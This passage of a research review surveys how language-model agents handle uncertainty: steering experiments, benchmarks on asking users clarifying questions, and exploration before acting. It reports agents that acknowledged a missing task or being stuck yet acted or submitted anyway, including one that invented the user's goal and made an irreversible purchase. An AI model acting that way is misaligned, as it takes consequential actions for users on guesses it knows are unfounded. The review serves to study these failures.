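An older experiment, *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024), used steering to change exploration itself. The open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B chose repeatedly between two buttons with noisy payoffs. It soon settled on one, even when both paid 100 on average. Raising the temperature made its wording more random but hardly changed its choices.

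At each point in a set of recorded games, Rahn and colleagues had the model respond 25 times and measured the entropy of its choices. They combined the activations from these points, giving more weight to those where the choices varied most, and added the result to the model's activations while it wrote its reasoning and its choice. The model became much less likely to commit early to one button. Its reasoning, which had favoured words such as "superior" and "maximize", now contained more words such as "uncertainty" and "volatility".

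The pattern had no effect after the researchers shuffled its numbers. The original pattern also worked when the prompt described slot machines instead of buttons, so its effect did not depend on the wording of one task.

But the pattern tracks uncertainty about what to do, which is different from uncertainty about the payoffs. An agent that has pressed two equally good buttons a thousand times each has accurate estimates of their payoffs, but its choices may vary because it has no reason to prefer either. Conversely, UCB can choose a button without any variation because it has little evidence about that button. Rahn and colleagues measured how much the choices varied, not whether the extra presses went to the button with less evidence. Steering may therefore have produced random rather than directed exploration.

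### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. They asked models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if all its answers were wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, to find features that were active mainly on known names or mainly on unknown ones. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

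Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The features affected how the model retrieved facts, since the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network.

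These features register familiarity, but a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature related to wrong answers. It distinguished a right answer from a wrong one in about 73% of pairs, and in ordinary text it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown facts.

The steering was also very strong, with a push about twice the size of the activations. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the feature matters at the strengths it normally reaches. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown names, which raised the share that the model declined from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature, at the name only, to a value near the top of its normal range, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. At the far higher value that the original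 steering reached, the share rose by 12 points.

Che and Li also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined, which again was not clearly above zero. Their method can detect effects within the normal range, since a pattern linked to refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points. The model therefore seems to make little use of this feature when deciding whether to answer.

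Familiarity may still matter in another form. Che and Li repeated the copying with a broader pattern, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-name value reproduced 89% of the difference in declining, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The pattern is nearly enough to make Llama decline, though Llama may have other ways of getting there. Gemma depends more on the pattern but also needs something else.

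The same objection applies to the DeepMind experiment, though probably less strongly, because its strongest push was only about 6% of the size of Gemma's activations. But even a small push could take a signal outside its normal range if that range is narrow.

Familiarity can have a strong effect in one model and none in another. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B as it answered questions in Polish about athletes. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards familiarity cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up biographies instead. Three other models, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, carried a similar signal but never declined in 1,600 answers each. Gemma declined more than half of the questions about real people but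 only 3% of those about real cities. Training apparently determines whether a model acts on the signal, and on which topics.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2 2B's activations to identify, without error, whether a question was about something real or something invented, such as the capital of "Norlandia". But when they added the activation pattern that separated the two kinds of question, the model declined to answer less often and made up more answers. As in Okcu and colleagues' grid worlds, adding a pattern linked to a behaviour did not produce that behaviour.

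### When the text doesn't contain the answer

A question can also be unanswerable because the provided text lacks a necessary fact. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on three sets of questions, including some that lacked a document needed for the answer. Just before each response, they compared the model's strongest tendency to start answering with its strongest tendency to start declining.

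This comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues then scaled parts of the network up or down and found that a median of about 5% of them affected the choice. The parts that pushed the models towards answering tended to act early, while those that pushed them towards declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the choice. A small program that used the activity of these parts to decide was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own comparison.

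A signal that a document is missing is closer to what a searching agent needs than a signal that a name is familiar, because it changes with the information available, but it doesn't indicate which document to look for. None of the steering experiments changed the model's represented probability of one state of the world relative to another. In the museum example, an experiment that did this would raise the agent's represented probability that the painting is in room B, leave everything else unchanged, and record whether the agent goes to look there.

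## Asking the user about an incomplete request

A user tells an agent to send the sales report, but there are four sales reports. The unknown part of the world state is which report the user wants. The agent can't look this up on the web as it could a news story, so it has to ask the user or guess from the context.

### How much an answer is worth

One measure of a question's usefulness is its expected information gain, or how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the entropy of the user's possible goals before the question, minus the average entropy after the answer.

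Suppose the four reports cover Europe and Asia in the first and second quarters, and the user is equally likely to want any of them. The entropy is then 2 bits. Either answer to "Europe or Asia?" leaves two equally likely reports, or 1 bit of entropy, so the expected information gain is 1 bit. If the agent instead asks "Do you want Europe's second quarter?", a yes has a probability of 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty. A no leaves three equally likely reports, or about 1.58 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.81 bits.

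If all four reports are in the same file, the agent should just send the file, and neither question is worth asking.

The more informative of two questions can be the less useful one. Suppose Europe's second quarter has its own file, the other three reports share another, and the agent can send only one file. Without asking, it should send the shared file, which is right 75% of the time. Asking whether the user wants Europe's second quarter raises this to 100%. Asking "Europe or Asia?" leaves it at 75%, because if the user answers "Europe", the two files are equally likely to be right. Unlike expected information gain, the value of information takes into account what the agent will do with the answer.

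Calculating the gain over every goal a user might have is impractical, so Deng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a simpler reward. The reward was how much a question and its answer raised the probability that the model gave to a written statement of the user's real goal. Not asking earned zero. With the trained model asking the questions, an agent completed 17.8% of retail and airline tasks, compared with 15.4% without any questions and 14.9% with the untrained model. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task and the untrained one 4.2. The reward depends on a probability for the user's goal, but the trained model outputs only a question. It may choose that question because it represents what the user might want, or because it has learned which questions usually help.

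### How often agents ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and removed details from the instructions, such as which file to use or what counts as a top customer. The resulting 285 incomplete tasks covered work with software tools, office work in a simulated company, and code repairs. The researchers first ran agents on these tasks to see whether the missing details mattered. The agents always failed on 121, had varying results on 94, and reliably filled the gap themselves on 70.

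They then let five models question a simulated user, a language model that had the missing details. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

| | Software tools | Office work | Code repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
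| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was not very selective about when to ask. Agents could reliably supply the missing information themselves in 20 of the 100 software-tool tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts overall, so it must have asked in at least 85% of its attempts at those 20. Asking raised both models' completion rates on these tasks by 32 percentage points, but Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions as GPT-5.2.

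Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive an interruption seemed. They told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive. Sonnet asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The number of questions fell by 53%, but the improvement from asking fell by only 35%, so the questions Sonnet dropped were, on average, less than half as useful as the ones it kept. An agent that weighs the benefit of asking against the disruption should show this pattern, unlike the models that consulted an expert more often when doing so had a small cost. Sonnet may partly have been following instructions, because the executive prompt told it to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, but it still had to judge which missing information would cause such a failure.

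The wording of the request also affected whether agents asked. When the researchers replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong guess. Deleting the detail may have made the gap easier to notice. The agent lacks the same information in both cases, so a difference in how often it asks counts against the agent on cue control.

### Asking too late

An answer helps less once the agent has done much of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of the LHAW tasks. They prevented agents from asking and instead supplied the missing detail after a set share of the actions an agent usually needs with full instructions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the software-tool tasks.

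| Missing detail | Full instructions | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 70% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| The input, such as which data to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal late has already worked towards the wrong one. A missing input affects fewer of the agent's steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring. Each row is based on at most 28 combinations of model and task, so the small differences mean little. Late answers can still help. In code repairs, agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the work succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it.

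In another 300 sessions, on office tasks, agents could ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In Pu and colleagues' office tasks, the same three models had asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts. Gulati and colleagues used only seven underlying tasks, which may explain some of the difference, but how often a model asks also depends on the set-up.

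An agent that asks a question late in a task may have been uncertain from the start and put off asking, or it may have noticed that a detail was missing only when it reached the step that needed it.

### Needless questions and missed ones

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) penalise agents both for asking needless questions and for failing to ask necessary ones. Each of the 300 database and coding tasks has three to five deliberate flaws, which can be missing details, ambiguous phrases or contradictions. A simulated person answers a question only if it concerns one of these flaws.

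Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. The score, Ask-F1, combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives a score of 14.5%.

| | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
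| *Database tasks* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| *Coding tasks* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 2.0% |

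With full information, the same models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4's questions were about missing information as often as Claude's, but GPT-5.4 left most of the gaps unresolved. Gemini resolved far more of them, partly by asking broad or poorly targeted questions. *ClarEval* (2026) describes an extreme case among coding agents, which sometimes ask "Can you provide more details?" without saying which details they need. Such an agent resembles the capuchins that peeked more when they lacked information but did not peek in the right direction.

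Claude's questions on the database tasks depended on what it found as it worked. When the researchers removed its access to the database and left it only the task description, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A habit of asking for more detail about every request would not explain that drop.

Claude did not always act on the gaps it noticed. In 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

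Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to ask about gaps in a request. The model received 0.3 points for each question about a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a further reward based on the share of gaps it found. Training on either database or coding tasks improved its questions on the other. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. The transfer supports this, because a habit tied to database vocabulary would not carry over to code. But the two sets of tasks had the same kinds of gap and the same tool for asking, so the model could instead have learned a routine that suits this benchmark.

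### Asking for what the user can supply

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to question a simulated user about an incomplete bug report before a separate coding agent started work. They first estimated which kinds of missing information were most closely linked to failure, and found that error messages had the strongest link. They then rewarded CLARITI for asking for something not already in the report, avoiding stock questions, asking what the user could answer, and asking about the kinds of information that mattered most.

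| | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 asks | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI asks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report | 41.6% | 0 |

On the 250 test reports, CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, and the main difference was in the number of questions. CLARITI devoted 26% of its questions to errors, compared with GPT-5's 10%. With a version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions, the coding agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. A user who reports a bug can copy an error message but usually can't describe the program's internal state, so even a question about something important is useless if the user can't answer it.

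CLARITI's success doesn't require represented uncertainty. The weights for the different kinds of information were the same for every report, so the model could earn much of its reward by learning that error messages are usually worth requesting. But it couldn't follow a completely fixed routine, because it also had to avoid asking for what a report already contained. On one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user could not answer, and CLARITI asked none.

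### Unclear requests and difficult tasks

Every task in LHAW and HiL-Bench is incomplete, so neither measures how often an agent asks the user a question when the request is complete. *AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses this by matching cases where an agent should hold back with cases where it should act. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) instead made half of the requests incomplete in two text environments, the online shop WebShop and the simulated household ALFWorld.

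An agent may report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, but only an unclear request is a reason to question the user. To separate these causes, Matsnev's prompt required the agent to report two numbers at each step. The first was its confidence that its next action would help, and the second was its uncertainty about the request, from 0 if the goal was fully specified to 1 if critical details were missing. The agent had to question the user if its uncertainty about the request was 0.5 or higher.

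In ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 with two numbers asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. With a single confidence score, these figures were 26% and 64%. In WebShop, using two numbers instead of one raised GLM-4.7's figures from 30% and 63% to 83% and 69%. But GPT-5.1 did badly in WebShop even with two numbers. It asked for clarification on only 11% of the incomplete requests, and only 27% of the requests it asked about were incomplete.

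Matsnev ranks the methods by F1, the same combination of precision and recall as in HiL-Bench. When half of the requests are incomplete, F1 is generous to agents that ask indiscriminately. An agent that asked every time would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower in ALFWorld, at 0.64, although it asked far more selectively.

The wording of the ALFWorld requests may also have signaled which ones were incomplete. Matsnev's examples of incomplete ALFWorld requests include "put a mug somewhere", whereas he made WebShop requests incomplete just by deleting words such as "black" or "leather". An agent could do well in ALFWorld by asking whenever a request contained "something" or "somewhere".

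Changing the threshold gives some indication of whether the numbers tracked degrees of uncertainty. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 in ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking, and its recall fell from 48% to 4%. It had mostly been reporting values around the middle of the scale, so they served as little more than a yes or no. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp kept asking about nearly all the incomplete requests, and its precision rose from 59% to 80%, so its higher values marked the less complete requests. In WebShop, however, the same change lowered both DeepSeek's precision and its recall. Each result comes from one run of about 100 tasks.

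The method also slightly reduced success. Across five sets of tasks and five models, agents using two numbers completed 27.0% of tasks, while agents using a single score completed 28.6%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the task. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong guess, which matter more when buying a coat than when opening a drawer.

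### Noticing that something is missing

An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't notice that a request is incomplete. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply given the questions, the models usually answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

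The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their judgements were weaker than they look. A model that can detect an ambiguity when asked about it may not have detected it while answering. Answering without asking can also be a sensible default, since a user who meant a different film can easily say so.

A wrong guess wastes more of the user's time when the answer is a long report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, which search the literature and write reports with citations. They removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's stated preferences from research questions, then sorted the agents' responses. The ranges below cover three sets of questions with all of these details removed.

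| | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13% to 18% | 8% to 33% | 55% to 74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% to 1% | 13% to 51% | 48% to 87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5% to 2% | 6% to 18% | 80% to 93% |

The reports were much worse at meeting the users' original needs. On one set of questions, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so the main problem was that the reports answered a different question. For example, when a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs.

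Stating an assumption did not reliably help. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, when a guess is more likely to be wrong.

The last column probably overstates how often the agents missed something they could have detected. For example, a question about a drug for bleeding makes sense as written but is broader than the one the user had in mind, and nothing in it shows that a detail is missing. Pu and colleagues tried to exclude such cases from LHAW. An agent may also register a gap without writing about it.

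### Acting on "xxxx"

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models requests with an obvious gap. They took 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text environment for simple science experiments. At each moment they replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" but kept the earlier actions, the current observation and the list of available actions. The prompt told the model that it could either act or ask the user a question. Five models responded ten times at each moment. The table shows how often they acted.

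| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol asked for the task in all its other responses.

In some cases, the context suggested a next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. In other cases, the agent still had to choose an object, a place or a procedure. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the context suggested a next step and in 28.9% when a choice was open. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 60.2% and 1.8%. Qwen3-8B acted at similar rates in both situations in ALFWorld, 99.5% and 95.4%.

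Liu and colleagues stress that such a context doesn't establish what the user wants, but it is still evidence, because the earlier actions were recorded when the task was visible. If an agent has carried a phone to a safe, the user probably wanted the phone in the safe. Acting is then a reasonable default, especially when the agent can easily undo the action. GPT-5.6-Sol's behaviour in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld is consistent with inferring the task when possible and asking otherwise. Qwen3-8B's behaviour looks much more like a routine of continuing the earlier actions.

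GPT-5.6-Sol's tendency to act is harder to defend in WebShop. At half of the WebShop moments, the user's choice of at least one option, such as colour, was still open, and the model acted in 89.2% of those responses. When every option already had a selection, it acted every time, although the next step was usually a purchase it can't undo.

Some models wrote that the task was missing and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop and acknowledged the missing task in 920 of those responses. A separate model labelled the responses and judged that all 920 actions depended on details the agent didn't have. In one response, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was not stated, reasoned that the user must have wanted grey curtains because the model itself had just selected grey, and bought them. These models acted despite having evidence of their own ignorance in the text they were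 processing. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the missing task in fewer than 3% of its actions, but it typically returned only a sentence or two of reasoning, so it may have registered the problem more often than it wrote.

A task of "xxxx" is also very unusual, and a model might mistake it for an error that no user is there to correct, so Liu and colleagues ran whole tasks with more ordinary gaps. When the models were free to ask, they asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol asked more often when the missing information mattered more, but still far too rarely. In ALFWorld, where a request might be shortened to "kettle shelf", it never asked and still completed 90.0% of the tasks, compared with 94.7% with full instructions, so questions would have helped it little. In ScienceWorld, where a request might omit which box to use for which result, it asked the user in only 21.3% of attempts,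 and its success rate fell from 84.0% with full instructions to 52.0%. It failed 62 ScienceWorld tasks that it had completed with full instructions, and in 59 of them it had asked nothing.

### How training can weaken the influence of the task

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on demonstrations may produce this habit. If a demonstration shows an agent buying a product, a model can predict the purchase either by checking the product against the request or by continuing a familiar sequence of clicks. Both methods give the correct prediction, so training does not favour checking.

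They trained seven open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on demonstrations that included the full task. During training, they tracked attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier parts of the text. Attention to the task description generally fell, and attention to the current observation rose. This alone doesn't prove that the task mattered less, because later parts of the text can carry information about it.

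The researchers therefore tested the models' actions directly by keeping the context the same and replacing the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, the recorded action might select blue on a page where the user now wanted red. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the recorded action in 2.6% of its responses before training and 42.9% after. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 0.6% to 14.3%. The share increased in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Some of the early rise may reflect models learning to write valid actions, but in those same 20 combinations the share was also higher after all 800 updates than after the first 20.

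Qwen3-8B still repeated unsuitable actions after the researchers trained it on demonstrations that restated the task before each action. In one case, it correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

A different training method helped somewhat. It penalised a model if the demonstrated response became less sensitive to a change of task than it had been at the start of training. On kinds of task absent from the training data, Qwen3-8B's average success rate was 47.6% with this method, compared with 42.5% with ordinary training, and it repeated unsuitable actions less often. Most of these results come from fairly small models trained on one environment at a time, so they show how a routine of carrying on can arise, but not that GPT-5.6-Sol acquired its behaviour this way.

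## Exploring an unfamiliar environment before acting

An agent may be able to find missing information without asking the user. It can list the files in a folder, open a drawer, run a test on some code, or press a control to see what happens. Unlike a web search, such a probe acts on the environment and may change it. It may also be a step in the task. An agent that has to fetch a mug from a drawer must open the drawer even if it is sure what is inside.

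*MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024), a set of tests for language-model agents, distinguishes two kinds of exploration. In one test, an agent receives several questions about a computer system and searches the system for the answers. In the other, it explores first and sees the questions only afterwards. An agent that has the questions can judge which folders are worth opening, but an agent without them has to guess what it will need later, and searching everywhere may be the best it can do. A thorough search is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents any particular question as unanswered.

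### Quizzes after the task

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tested what agents learn about an environment while doing tasks in it. Their method, Task2Quiz, uses text games in which an agent moves between rooms, opens containers and finds keys. They built 30 games with up to 20 rooms and 32 objects, and chose 224 tasks that would together take a successful agent through as much of each game as possible. The agents then answered 1,967 questions, such as where an object was, which key fitted a lock or whether a box was locked.

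The correct answers depended on what each agent had done. If an agent had never entered the kitchen, the correct answer to a question about an apple there was "non-answerable". The quiz therefore also tests whether an agent can recognize what it has not found out. The table shows results for agents without a separate memory system.

| | Tasks completed | Location questions | Key and lock questions | Property questions | All questions |
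|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 63% | 44% | 36% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 68% | 49% | 28% | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 63% | 38% | 36% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 63% | 44% | 44% | 59% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is exploration rather than memory retrieval. Adding a memory system rarely improved the scores much and often lowered them. The agents did worst on properties they could discover only by interacting with an object, such as whether a box was locked.

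But the scoring allows for incomplete exploration, since an agent that had never tried the box could still get the question right by answering "non-answerable". The agents did badly on property questions whether or not they had seen the evidence, so they also seem to have lost track of what they had and hadn't checked. Some errors may have come from the wording, because the questions were about the start of the game, and an agent that had since unlocked a box might have called it unlocked.

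This scoring also makes the totals hard to compare. Qwen3-32B completed about half as many tasks as the other models but had the highest quiz score, possibly because it had seen less, so "non-answerable" was correct more often. An agent that never left the first room could score close to 100% by answering "non-answerable" almost every time.

The instructions for playing did not mention a quiz, so the agents had little reason to open boxes that their tasks didn't require. Leaving those boxes closed therefore doesn't count against represented uncertainty, but giving a definite answer about a box they had never touched does.

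### A period of free exploration

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead told agents to explore. They gave each agent up to 100 steps and no task in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game about gathering materials and making objects from them. The agent could stop whenever it judged it had explored enough, and then wrote a summary of what it had learned. The researchers measured the agent's coverage, the share of listed places, objects and possible actions that it had discovered. They then gave the summary to a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much the summary changed that model's success on tasks.

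| Model that explored | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to complete tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have stopped exploring when little was left to find. In ALFWorld it stopped after 62 steps on average, with 97% coverage, and in ScienceWorld it used 98 steps and reached 89%. GPT-4.1 stopped after 25 steps in ALFWorld, with only 52% coverage. Long explorations were not always thorough, since Qwen3-4B used 88 steps in ScienceWorld and covered only 29%. The small models often repeated themselves or stopped early.

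Training on tasks alone reduced coverage further. In one bedroom, an agent trained this way stopped exploring at the first step, without opening any of the four drawers. It then wrote in its summary that it needed to explore to learn more about the objects. It had recognized that it lacked information but did not act on this, much like the agents that noted a missing task and carried on anyway.

Ye and colleagues then trained models on a mix of tasks and free exploration, with a reward for coverage. The table shows average success rates across the three environments.

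| | Task at once | Exploration first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed training | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed training | 70.9% | 73.1% |

Only the models with mixed training benefited from exploring first, and they also did better without it. One reason may be that they were less likely to get stuck. When they failed, agents trained only on tasks had repeated an action 63% of the time, compared with 25% for agents with mixed training.

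Some of the trained agent's probes look well targeted. In the same bedroom, it tried to examine a book on the bed and nothing happened, so it picked the book up and examined it successfully. It then tried to take a laptop while holding the book, and found that it could carry only one object. But the reward for coverage would also favour a routine of opening every container and trying every action. To follow that routine without repeating itself, an agent would need to keep track of what it hadn't tried, but not which unknown facts mattered.

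The researchers tested transfer by moving objects in ALFWorld, changing what an agent had to do before using some of them, and adding similar-looking distractors. The agent that had mixed training and explored before acting showed the smallest drop in performance. It therefore relied less on memorised locations than the other agents did, although it was still in the kind of household it had trained in.

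### Stating the probabilities

An agent may also explore badly because it can't judge how likely each possibility is. Ding and colleagues' Calibrate-Then-Act method includes estimates of these probabilities in the agent's prompt. One of their games shows how an agent can use them. Three boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28 of holding a prize, and each check multiplied the prize's value by 0.2. Choosing the second box without checking is worth 0.68 on average. Checking it first, and choosing the third if it is empty, finds the prize 96% of the time but is worth only 0.2 × 0.96, or about 0.19. Qwen3-8B without reasoning checked the first box and then the second, a strategy worth less than 0.05 on average. If each check multiplied the value by 0.9 instead, checking the second box first would be worth about 0.86, so the agent should check it before choosing.

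Qwen3-8B with reasoning did much worse when the prompt left out the probabilities, but this does not show that it failed to represent its uncertainty. The researchers drew new probabilities at random for each game, so the model had no way to know them unless the prompt gave them.

Another task was fairer because the agent could learn the probabilities from experience. The agent had to write code to read a data file without knowing three features of its format, such as which character separated the values. It could test one feature at a time or guess the format and run its code. Given the clues in the file's name, the most likely option for each feature was right about 67% of the time, so a guess at all three would be right about 30% of the time.

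Suppose each test multiplies the final reward by 0.9 and each run of the code by 0.95. Testing all three features before running the code gives 0.9³ × 0.95, or about 0.69. Running the code on a guess, and testing only if it fails, gives

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.69 ≈ 0.75.

The agent should therefore guess first. If each run multiplies the reward by 0.65 instead, testing first gives 0.47 and guessing first gives 0.41, so the agent should test first.

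After training on the task, Qwen3-8B always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, whatever the costs, even though its training examples contained the links between file names and formats. A second version was trained on the same examples, but its prompt also stated the probabilities, which a small separate network had learned from the file names. This version adjusted its choice to the costs. That difference in behaviour matters more here than the second version's slightly higher average reward (0.268 compared with 0.259).

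On factual questions, the researchers got the stated probability by asking Qwen3-8B how confident it was and rescaling its answers, which had differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. When they put the rescaled figure in the prompt, the model gave much more weight to how much looking up the answer would reduce its reward. The model's reports therefore contained some information about what it knew, but it had not turned that information into a usable probability.

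If an agent explores well only when the prompt spells out the uncertainty, part of what guides its exploration comes from the prompt rather than the agent. In the box game, however, Qwen3-8B had to update the stated probabilities itself. If it found the second box empty, the probability for the third rose from 0.28 to 0.875, a figure the prompt did not give. The model can apparently update and use a probability once it has a starting estimate, but it is less clear that it forms a good one without help.

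The model also depended heavily on the figures it received. When the researchers supplied confidently wrong probabilities for the file formats, the model earned an average reward of 0.203, compared with 0.251 when they gave every option the same probability. A model with its own reliable estimate could have given the wrong figures less weight.

### Games with undisclosed rules

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games, nobody tells the agent what is uncertain. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent sees coloured grids and a list of available actions, but gets no explanation of the objects, the controls or the goal. In one game, it must work out that small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles should match a reference colour and which should differ from it.

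The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), distinguishes actions that explore a game from actions that carry out a strategy, but the score counts both. The score for a level is the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the agent's number, squared, so an agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. This penalises exploration, which ALFWorld does not, and an agent must stop exploring reasonably soon to score well. But a high score isn't enough to establish that each probe addressed an open question, because an agent could earn it either by choosing informative probes or by recognising a familiar type of game and guessing the rules.

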